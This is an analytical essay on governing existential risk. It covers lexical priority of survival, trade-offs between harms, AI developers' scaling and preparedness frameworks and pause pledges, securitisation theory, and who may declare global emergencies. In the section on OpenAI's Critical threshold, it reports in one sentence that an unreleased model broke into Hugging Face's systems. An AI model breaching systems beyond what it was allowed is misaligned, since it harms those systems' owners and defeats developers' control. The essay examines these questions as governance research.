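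The claim that extinction cannot be ranked against other harms undermines the priority it is supposed to defend, because it leaves no reason to put extinction first. The claim is more plausible for a few hard comparisons, such as extinction and permanent tyranny, but these create a practical problem. Suppose an agency's present policy carries a 1 per cent chance of a permanent dictatorship. The agency may reasonably switch to a policy with a 1 per cent chance of extinction, because neither outcome is worse than the other. For the same reason, it may later switch to a policy with a 1 per cent chance of a harsher dictatorship. Each switch is defensible, but the agency ends up with a plainly worse policy than the one it started with. It can avoid this by recording the policies it has given up and never adopting one that is worse than any of them.

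### Lexical priority and its thresholds

A planner who gives survival lexical priority considers other goods only when two options carry exactly the same risk of extinction. The term comes from dictionary order, in which second letters affect the order of two words only if their first letters are the same.

Suppose the planner can either end malaria, which kills roughly 600,000 people a year, or lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Lowering the risk would save an expected 0.008 lives among people now alive. Including Bostrom's 10^16 future lives raises the expected number to 10,000, about as many as malaria kills in a week. The planner must still choose to lower the risk, however many people have malaria and however much they suffer.

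Ties are also extremely rare. Almost any decision, such as where to build a hospital, could change the chance of extinction by some minute amount, so the planner would never get to consider anything else. John Rawls, who gave basic liberties lexical priority over economic gains in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), warned that the later principles in such an order never come into play unless the earlier ones set definite requirements that people can meet. "Respect freedom of speech" comes close to being such a requirement, but "reduce the chance of extinction" does not, because people can always do a little more to reduce it.

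Automated cars have the same problem on a smaller scale. Goodall discusses a proposal to make a car prioritise avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. If such a car were about to hit another vehicle, it might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of avoiding the collision instead of braking, which would make the collision much milder. The ranking is reasonable, but applying it without considering probability or severity makes the car dangerous.

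One way to soften lexical priority is to ignore changes in risk below some minimum, such as one in a million. The planner can then end malaria, but a programme that lowers the risk by slightly more than the minimum still outranks everything else, while one that lowers it by slightly less is ignored.

A ceiling on the total risk is more promising. Survival might come first until the chance of extinction this century is below 1 in 10,000, after which planners would weigh it against other goods. But people who accept Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for AI alone put the risk at a thousand times that ceiling. They would have to devote all their resources to getting below it, and perhaps never succeed. The ceiling works better for a single avoidable hazard. A society can fully meet the demand not to create mirror bacteria and then turn to other things, which is the situation Rawls had in mind.

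Some moral philosophers instead hold that a prohibition applies until obeying it would lead to enormous harm. Larry Alexander, a legal philosopher, objected in 2000 that this has strange results near the threshold. If officials may torture one person to save 1,000 people but not 999, they could make the torture permissible by putting one more person in danger. A defender can reply that every legal limit, including a speed limit, is somewhat arbitrary, but nobody claims that a speed limit marks the point at which driving faster becomes wrong in itself.

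All these thresholds produce a jump that is hard to justify. A planner can avoid it by giving extinction a very large but finite weight. If each death in an extinction counts a hundred times as much as other deaths, cutting extinction risk by one in a trillion is worth as much as preventing 0.8 other deaths, and ending malaria comes first. This is a sensible way to express special concern about extinction, but it allows extinction risk to be traded against other harms.

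### Rights limit the prevention of extinction too

Many people also think that individual rights may not be traded for other benefits. Suppose a government could lower the risk from engineered pathogens by detaining 10,000 innocent biologists. If survival has lexical priority, the government must detain them for any reduction in risk, even one in a trillion, whereas if their rights have lexical priority, it may not detain them even for a reduction of ten percentage points. Refusing trade-offs on principle gives no basis for deciding which of the two should have priority.

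Robert Nozick's distinction between goals and side constraints, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), removes part of the conflict between preventing catastrophe and respecting rights. Someone whose goal is to minimize murders might have to commit one, while someone who treats the ban on murder as a constraint does not murder anyone. A government can obey two constraints at once by neither making dangerous pathogens nor detaining innocent biologists. But these constraints do not oblige it to stop other people from making pathogens, and most existential risk policy tries to stop other people from creating such dangers. A planner who wants prevention to override rights has to argue for that ranking separately.

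Defenders of rights also struggle with small risks. An absolute right against any risk would rule out driving, because every driver endangers strangers. Goodall describes a patent for an automated car that travels between a large truck and a small car. To minimise expected harm, it keeps further from the truck and closer to the small car, which shifts some risk onto the small car's occupants without their consent. That seems unfair, but it is hard to say at what probability of harm it violates their rights. Most theories that allow some risks, or exceptions in emergencies, also need a threshold.

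### The economist's reply

Economists often reply that such trades are unavoidable, because money spent on one thing cannot go to another. A government that turns down a $100 billion programme to cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 implicitly values preventing extinction at less than $1,000 trillion. If it then pays $10 billion to cut the same risk by one in a million, it implicitly values preventing extinction at $10,000 trillion or more. Stating a price in advance would at least have exposed the inconsistency.

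A common scale for harms can look shocking when written down. Goodall reproduces an illustrative calculation from a Google patent for an automated car deciding whether to change lanes. Hitting a pedestrian has a penalty of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, while losing information from a camera has a penalty of 10 and a probability of 10 per cent. Penalty times probability is 1 in both cases, so the two dangers count equally. A car whose designers left this trade-off unstated would still endanger pedestrians. Leaving trade-offs unstated can lead to more deaths. In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that the United States could save about 60,000 more people a year, for the same money, by moving funds from expensive life-saving measures to cheaper ones.

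Defenders of incommensurability answer that people can choose under scarcity without a common scale. A parent with one free evening may have good reasons to spend it with a sick friend instead of a child, without believing that friendship is worth some number of units of parenthood. Raz thinks reasons often rule out the bad options and leave several acceptable ones, and people simply choose among those. An economist can calculate an exchange rate from the choice afterwards, but this does not show that the person used one, and the same person's next choice may imply a different rate.

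The rejoinder is right about what choosing involves, but it does not justify waste. Suppose one laboratory programme cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million for $1 billion, and another cuts it by three in a million for the same amount. Moving money from the first to the second lowers the risk without taking anything from hospitals or schools, so officials can justify the move without an exchange rate. Tengs and Graham's gain is also of this kind, because the comparison is between lives and lives. Once officials have made all such improvements, any further safety requires giving up something else. They can then use a price, a vote or a deliberate judgement, but they should record what they gave up.

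### How people judge these trade-offs

Officials have a reason to hide these choices, because people dislike seeing them made. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues had participants read about a hospital administrator who could save a five-year-old boy with a $1 million liver transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. In another version, the administrator had to choose between two children who both needed a transplant. Tetlock calls the choice between a life and money a taboo trade-off, and the choice between two lives a tragic one.

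Participants condemned the administrator for choosing the hospital's other needs over the boy. They also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so at once, as if even considering the money were a fault. When he had to choose between two children, long thought improved their opinion of him. People who had read about a taboo trade-off were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign, which the researchers interpret as moral cleansing. W. Kip Viscusi found a similar reaction among mock jurors, who punished companies more severely if the companies had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save.

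These reactions show what people think of a decision-maker's character, but they do not prove that the trade-off is wrong. The hospital's other needs may include saving other children. When officials explain what else the money could do for people's health, a taboo trade-off becomes a tragic one, which the public finds easier to accept. Officials can use the same explanation to disguise a decision that was really about money.

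The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because extinction would end everything humanity might still achieve. He expected most people to disagree. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), replacing the smaller war with a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity. Only about 23 per cent of their British sample agreed with Parfit that the difference between this catastrophe and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and this one.

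The share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad rose to about 44 per cent when the victims were zebras, about 47 per cent when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and about 50 per cent when the researchers reminded participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. It rose to about 77 per cent when they told participants that survivors would have a future better than today's in every way. Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and give little thought to the future.

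The experiments provide little evidence that the public already gives survival lexical priority. The evidence against this is not very strong either, because a brief reminder doubled the share who agreed with Parfit. The questions also concerned catastrophes that had certainly happened, and someone can think extinction uniquely bad but still accept a tiny chance of it in return for a cure for malaria.

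### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI developers have tried to set fixed limits on their own work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework for doing so, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. It committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. In Nozick's terms, Anthropic's pledge to pause was a constraint, because it restricted the company's conduct regardless of what other companies did.

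Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could be less safe. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises some minimum protections, including some against people seeking help to make biological weapons. It also promises regular reports on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, which is much closer to statistical risk management than the old pledge.

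Whether Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model now depends on its competitors.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads and no rival is close | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All close rivals can make strong safety arguments | Delay until Anthropic matches or exceeds their protection |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy as cheaply | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
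| At least one close rival has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the others and is probably the most dangerous of the four situations. Defenders of the change would say that a pause by one company achieves least in this situation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to change his mind, and that is also a reason for a company to bind itself in advance.

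Critics also objected to the change's effect on people who had relied on the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argues that the change broke important promises and so made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. A commenter on the forum thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic could have made its pledge conditional on its rivals' conduct from the beginning. A limit is useful to others partly because they can plan around it, which they can't do if the company may remove it when it starts to bind.

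Later revisions have not restored the pledge. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

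OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI did not promise to stop at a given capability. The company may not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. For a "Critical" capability, it must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general instruction.

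OpenAI announced at that time that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached this level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped many Astra projects until they met a tougher security standard. By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI described its measures as part of a wider tightening, not only a response to the breach.

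OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company planned to restrict the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra widely, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

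OpenAI followed its rule when it released a Critical model, because the rule requires sufficient safeguards rather than a halt. The threshold had some effect, since work stopped and access to the most dangerous features narrowed. But the framework does not say how small a risk must be to count as "sufficiently" minimised, and the group that advises on this consists of OpenAI's own leaders. A nuclear operator, by contrast, must meet a standard written by the state.

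OpenAI was also rewriting the framework in August, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. The company presented the revision as a way to strengthen its protections, and a framework that dates largely from 2023 may well need updating. But a company that revises a limit just as its models reach it has to show that it would have made the same changes if they had been far from the limit.

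### When rivals do not keep the limit

OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a sentence that critics singled out, according to Fortune (2025). A rival's release may be a good reason to relax a limit if the goal is to minimize total risk, but not if the limit is a constraint against endangering humanity, because such a constraint applies whatever rivals do. Similarly, a surgeon may not sell stolen organs just because another clinic does.

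Suppose a careful company's system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A careless rival's system has a 5 per cent chance if the careful company stays in the race, because the rival copies some of its safeguards, and a 7 per cent chance if the careful company drops out. The total risk is just under 6 per cent if the careful company stays in and 7 per cent if it drops out, so it should stay in. But if its absence would raise the rival's risk only to 5.5 per cent, dropping out is safer. The case for staying in therefore depends on how much the careful company influences its rival, which is difficult to measure and which its managers have a strong incentive to overestimate.

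Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes this influence is strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls it a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good practices to attract staff and customers. He concedes that a company at the front of the field also speeds up the whole field. He argues that developers must slow down, but considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

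Anthropic then did so without waiting for its rivals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that on 30 November the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company that delays only the release can still train a model and use it to build the next one.

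OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says this came "at a real competitive cost", but Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after its own announcement. A single day's trading cannot show that caution is profitable, but both episodes are evidence against the claim that no company can afford to stop alone. They are weaker evidence for relying on voluntary pauses, because the pauses were short and each company could end its own when it chose. Amodei has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on its own.

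Longer pauses probably need an agreement, and whether it would last depends on what each company gains by cheating. Suppose each of two developers values mutual restraint at 4, mutual racing at 2, and being the only one to hold back at 0. If racing ahead of a restrained rival is worth 3, each does best to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so the main problem is providing evidence that both are keeping to the agreement. If racing ahead is worth 5, each does best to race whatever the other does, and the agreement will fail unless somebody enforces it. Both companies talk as if they were in the first situation, but a company in the second would have reason to say the same things.

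OpenAI also writes that it would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gives up human control. Taken literally, this gives human control lexical priority, so the company would have to stop over even a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing control. Yet OpenAI considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so it presumably accepts some risk, though it does not say how much.

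It proposes common limits that no developer may cross without adequate safeguards. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A shared number would make promises easier to compare, though a model's skill at predicting text may be a poor guide to some dangerous behaviour. Pachocki did not specify what developers would have to achieve before crossing a limit, how anyone would measure it, or who would check. Without those details, a company could not prove to its rivals that it was keeping to the limit, and they would have no more reason to keep to it than they have now.

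## Deciding who may declare an emergency on humanity's behalf

A company can pause its own work, but only someone with authority over its rivals can make them pause too. People who say that humanity's survival is at stake are often asking for such authority, for themselves or for a government. Scholars of international relations have studied how such claims succeed, mostly in cases about the survival of a state.

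### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker with some standing claims that something people value, the "referent object", faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy, detention without trial or war.

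Before the Iraq war, the speaker was President George W. Bush and the claimed threat was weapons of mass destruction. The referent object was the United States and its allies, and the exceptional measure was the invasion of a country that had not attacked them. Bush's two main audiences were Congress and the UN Security Council. Congress authorised the use of force in October 2002, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. The Security Council did not give the further authorisation that the US and Britain sought in early 2003, and they invaded without it.

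Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that successful securitisation shows only that the speaker was persuasive, not that the claim was true. Claims about real dangers can also fail to persuade. The theory therefore does not help decide whether a hazard deserves worst-case treatment, but it does help show who gains power if people believe the hazard deserves it.

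When a speaker claims that humanity is under threat, it is unclear who the audience for that claim should be. Eight billion people cannot debate it together, and no parliament represents them. The UN Security Council comes closest, but it has only fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members can veto a decision. In practice, the speaker needs to persuade only one powerful government, which can then act in the name of people who never heard the claim.

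### Threats and risks

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguishes threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. A missile in flight is a threat, while an arsenal that crews can fire within minutes is a risk. People can stop defending themselves against a threat once it has passed, but managing a risk means changing the underlying conditions, which usually takes years and may never end. Corry calls the politics of managing risks "riskification" and considers it distinct from securitisation, with its own advantages and dangers.

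Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells instead treat it as a milder form of securitisation and contrast both forms with ordinary politics. The table applies their three categories to engineered pathogens.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical claim | A particular group is about to release a virus | Anyone can order dangerous DNA without a check | Checks on DNA orders would improve safety but cost money |
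| Aim | Stop the group | Make the whole system harder to misuse | Find the best balance between safety and other goods |
| What the claim helps to justify | Secrecy, raids and detention | Precautions and safety margins, even without a known attacker | A compromise |

By this standard, most existential risks are risks rather than threats most of the time. An engineered pathogen becomes a threat only when someone has it and intends to use it, or has already let it escape. A speaker who describes unchecked DNA orders as an imminent attack is asking for the powers in the first column with evidence that justifies only those in the second.

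### Sears's case for existential security

The political scientist Nathan Sears thought that dangers to humanity deserved the priority that states give to their own survival. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) compares national security, which protects the state, mainly against other states, with human security, which protects individuals from dangers such as poverty, disease and violence. He finds both inadequate for threats to the species, and warns that the national framework could make those threats worse. For example, a state that builds more warheads to deter a rival may be safer from conquest while both states become more exposed to a war that ends civilisation.

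Sears's alternative, existential security, makes humankind the object to be protected. He wants states and global institutions to protect it through mutual restraint and resilience, and to plan across generations. This would change what counts as strength, since a state could make itself safer by giving up a weapon if its rivals did too.

Scholars use the term macrosecuritisation for attempts to protect something larger than a state, such as a civilisation or all of humanity. In his 2023 doctoral dissertation, Sears examined why such attempts, on issues from the control of atomic energy to climate change and AI, so often fail. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's summary, he argues that great powers may reach agreement when they see a danger mainly as a threat to humanity, but that rivalry leads them to put their own power first when each sees it mainly as a matter of national security.

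### The attempt to control the atomic bomb

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy, whose tasks included proposing how to eliminate atomic weapons. Two months later an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. Any such plant under national control would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for.

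Bernard Baruch presented a revised American plan to the commission on 14 June. He opened by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). Baruch spoke for humanity, but the plan also protected American interests. The United States would keep its bombs until the new authority was working, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator.

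Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy atomic weapons, which only the United States had, and work out the controls afterwards. Under each plan, one side would have had to make itself vulnerable and trust the other to keep its word. In July the Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll, while Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb of their own. The commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

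The case fits Sears's finding but does not show that the national framing caused the failure, because rivalry could have produced both. If Stalin was determined to have a bomb, a different framing at the UN would not have stopped him. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov study these negotiations and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. They conclude that no attempt to securitise nuclear weapons or climate change on humanity's behalf has succeeded, and they trace the failures to a political system built around sovereign states.

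Failure also becomes harder to reverse over time. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses nuclear weapons to examine how states adopt a dangerous technology and become locked into it, and calls long-run reliance on these weapons "a recipe for catastrophe". Lewis-Jones adds that disarmament itself feels like a threat to nuclear states because they come to see the weapons as part of who they are.

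Biological weapons are a partial counterexample. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states gave up their programmes for reasons of national security before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States ended its programme in 1969, partly because it did not want to show weaker rivals how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In this case, national interest coincided with humanity's interest. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it. Lewis-Jones, who supports existential security, thinks it can succeed only if states come to see it as in their national interest. A speaker may therefore achieve more by showing each government what it stands to lose than by appealing to humanity alone.

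### Three objections to speaking for humanity

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit Sears with making explicit what other writers on existential risk had left vague, but they doubt that one can simply replace the state with humanity and keep the rest of the theory.

Critics object that the word "humanity" hides inequalities between groups. People differ in how much danger they cause and how much they face, and a speaker who claims to protect everyone can ignore both differences. Colonial powers often treated the people they ruled as less than fully human and justified violence against them in the name of civilisation. A more recent example of inequality is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids other members to acquire them. The treaty has probably made nuclear war less likely, which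 also benefits the states without weapons, but they have waited more than fifty years for results from the disarmament talks it promised.

The choice of definition can also determine what counts as worth protecting. Lewis-Jones defines existential security as protecting "advanced civilisation" as well as the species, and dismisses the value of futures in which that civilisation has collapsed. People who live with little industry might survive such a collapse and think their future still had value.

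Hobson and Corry's second objection is that treating risks as threats can make emergency measures permanent. A war ends, but knowledge of how to build a pathogen persists. In Corry's terms, politics based on threats allows extreme measures for a limited time, while politics based on risks allows moderate measures indefinitely. A government that combines the powers of the first with the timescale of the second can use extreme measures indefinitely. For example, the United States declared a state of emergency three days after the attacks of September 2001, and presidents were still renewing it more than twenty years later.

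Hobson and Corry also object that existential security would extend the habits of national security to the whole planet. These habits took shape around the 1940s, when governments began to speak of "national security" instead of war. They include secrecy, a division between "us" and "them", and the assumption that a sovereign will decide when the normal rules no longer apply. Humanity has no sovereign, so someone would have to take on the role, and Hobson and Corry fear that it would be a global security elite drawn from already powerful states.

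Humanity also has no outside enemy, at least on Earth, so a speaker who needs one has to find it among people. *Progressive and regressive securitisation* uses "regressive" for securitisation that revolves around a threatening Other, which implies that better kinds exist. When governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, they did not need to treat the manufacturers as enemies.

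Hobson and Corry leave open whether existential security would bring collective action against real dangers or help powerful states present their own interests as humanity's. In the same issue of the journal, Bernstein (2023) refers to the "antinomies of securitisation" in the subtitle of *Existential security and the governance challenge*. An antinomy is a conflict between two claims that both seem justified. The word fits this dispute because ordinary politics may be too slow for some dangers, but suspending it creates others.

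### Who defines the risk and the remedy

Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the researchers who tell governments what threatens humanity are a small, unrepresentative group who have defined existential risk according to their own view of a good future. Cremer and Kemp call this view the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism with the beliefs that one should maximise total wellbeing and that the distant future often matters most.

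Few people hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. The leading research centres were mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and depended heavily on very rich donors. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by two billionaires, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

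Cremer and Kemp accept that none of this shows the researchers are wrong. Their stronger argument is that the definition of the risk limits the choice of remedy. If failing to reach technological maturity is itself an existential catastrophe, then giving up a dangerous technology can look as bad as the disaster it might cause. That leaves developing safer technologies first or watching everyone closely enough to prevent misuse. Someone content with a less technological future has the simpler option of not building the dangerous technology. Cremer and Kemp note that Ord's *The Precipice* ranks AI as the greatest risk of the next hundred years but recommends research on making it safe rather than stopping or delaying it.

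This part of the charge is less accurate now than in 2021. Scientists who warned about mirror bacteria recommended that nobody make them, and leading AI developers have since paused some of their own work. But a few people made the decisions in each case, including the decision to resume the AI work.

Cremer and Kemp also warn of a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to danger by concentrating power at the top. Their main example is nuclear weapons. Fear of sudden war led the United States to give the president alone the authority to launch them. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up the telephone and seventy million people would be dead in twenty-five minutes. Giving one person this authority might make sense for answering an attack already on its way, but it is much harder to justify for a first strike, when the president chooses the moment and could ask Congress, as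 several proposed laws would require.

### Replies from urgency, inaction and shared survival

Defenders of existential security reply that some dangers require an immediate response. Lewis-Jones argues that the possibility of nuclear war is already an emergency, and cites a war game of a conflict over Taiwan in which three of fifteen runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. The game assumed a war between China and the United States, so it does not show how likely such a war is, but it suggests that nobody can count on controlling one.

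How much urgency matters depends on the hazard. If the number of people with a new disease doubles every three days, it grows about a thousandfold in a month, and a citizens' assembly that takes six months to report would be too late. But suppose a hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. Six months of deliberation would then carry about a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction. If a hurried remedy had a 1 per cent chance of producing a permanent tyranny and deliberation halved it, the delay would reduce the chance of tyranny by 1 in 200, ten times the extinction risk it carried. These figures are invented, but they show that urgency is a reason to act without wider consent only when waiting is more dangerous than a badly chosen remedy.

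Inaction is also a decision, and usually only a few people make it. A company that builds a dangerous system while everyone else debates exposes humanity to the danger without asking. A demand for democratic consent therefore applies at least as much to people who create risks as to those who want to prevent them. Cremer and Kemp would agree, since they name large technology firms, military-industrial complexes and powerful states among the main creators of such hazards. Their argument gives little support to a company that uses the lack of global consent as a reason to carry on.

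The most important reply is that nearly everyone wants to survive. Someone who rescues a crowd from a fire does not need a vote first, and Cremer and Kemp themselves think most people would agree on avoiding extinction. This answers the complaint that the goal is partisan, provided the goal is survival and not a particular kind of future, but it does not settle which means to use. Two people who both want to avoid a deadly pandemic may disagree about closing laboratories that study tropical diseases, particularly if only one of them lives where those diseases are common.

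### How governments and experts talk about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 speech acts about AI from US government bodies, technical experts and the press. They marked passages with codes such as "adversary", "regulation" and "militarization", then compared how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. For two of the codes, the table shows their share of each document's coded passages.

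| Document | Militarization | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, interim report (2019) | 10.67% | 3.34% |
| President Biden's executive order on AI (2023) | 1.60% | 20.32% |

The commission's report mentions China 696 times and describes AI largely as part of a contest with an adversary. The executive order mostly discusses risks to manage. A 2020 Congressional Research Service report was more military still, with 43.7 per cent of its codes under militarization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's task largely explains the language it uses. They think the president may matter too, since the threat-based documents came mostly from Donald Trump's first term and the risk-based ones from Joe Biden's, but they consider the sample too small to be sure.

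Technical experts more often spoke for humanity. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, called for international governance of potentially catastrophic risks. The Center for AI Safety went further in 2023 with a one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, instead took the national view in a 2024 essay, arguing that the "free world" needs protection, chiefly from China.

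These differences affect policy. A government that sees AI as a race may militarise it and take fewer precautions. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also give an example in which rivalry helps everyone. If the United States makes its AI companies guard their most advanced models so that China cannot copy them, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal. They favour treating AI as a risk within ordinary regulation, because treating it as a threat encourages a permanent sense of crisis and makes cooperation harder.

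The study examines what speakers said but not whether anyone believed them. Under the theory it uses, an issue is securitised only when an audience accepts the claim, so the 25 texts are mainly evidence of attempts to securitise an issue. The selection also ends in 2024, before the most serious incidents with AI systems.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official documents from the European Union, the United States and China published between 2023 and 2025. They built networks of words that appear within fifteen words of each other, and identified the best-connected terms and the words most closely associated with "safety". In the EU documents, the words associated with safety include "health" and "internal market", and the best-connected terms concern certification, such as "conformity assessment". In the American documents, safety is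 associated with "robustness" and "reliability". In the Chinese documents, *anquan* (safety or security) is associated with "stability", and the best-connected terms concern generated content and how to label it.

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China use the same vocabulary for different things. The EU certifies a product, the United States tries to improve a system's performance, and China manages part of its social order. If they are right, all three could sign a treaty on "AI safety" without agreeing on a common policy. The word counts do not fully establish this, because the EU documents include a detailed law and the Chinese ones a broad diplomatic initiative, and different kinds of text naturally use different words. But "humanity" is not among the leading terms that Guo and Zhang list for any of the three, although politicians in all of them have spoken of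 AI as a danger to the world. An agreement would probably have to name specific tests or forbidden acts, because the parties may not share an idea of what is at risk.

### Separating the alarm from the powers

One official can already declare an emergency for the whole world. Under the International Health Regulations, the director-general of the World Health Organization decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern, after hearing from a committee of experts. In July 2022 the committee could not agree on mpox, with six members for a declaration and nine against, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway.

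Letting the Director-General of the World Health Organization declare a health emergency is tolerable because the declaration gives him little power. He can issue recommendations, but governments decide whether to close borders or schools. The drawback is that they can also ignore him. After he declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, many governments did little until March. Still, the example suggests letting a few experts declare an emergency quickly while leaving coercive measures to bodies that answer to the people affected, since a false alarm then does much less harm.

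### Parliamentary votes

A vote can stop a government from acting on a claimed emergency. In August 2013 the House of Commons rejected military action against Syria over its use of chemical weapons, by 285 votes to 272, and David Cameron's government dropped its plans to take part. But in March 2003 the House had approved the invasion of Iraq by 412 votes to 149. Members depended on the government for intelligence, and the official Chilcot inquiry found in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with a certainty that the evidence did not justify. A vote is a much better check if legislators can question the analysts themselves and see where the analysts disagree.

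Fear also makes a legislature a weaker check. Three days after the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible, with only one vote against across both houses, and presidents later used that authorisation for operations in many countries. A vote can also come too late to matter. England's first Covid lockdown took legal effect on 26 March 2020, but the Commons did not vote on the regulations until 4 May. A legislature can avoid both problems by debating in advance what evidence would trigger which powers, and then, when a crisis comes, voting within days on whether that evidence has appeared.

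### Citizens' assemblies

Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery, usually adjusted to match the population by age, sex, region and education. They hear evidence, discuss it over several weekends and vote on recommendations. A lottery helps protect minorities from being overlooked. If a tenth of the population holds some view, a random committee of six has a 53 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it, while for an assembly of 100 the chance is about 1 in 38,000.

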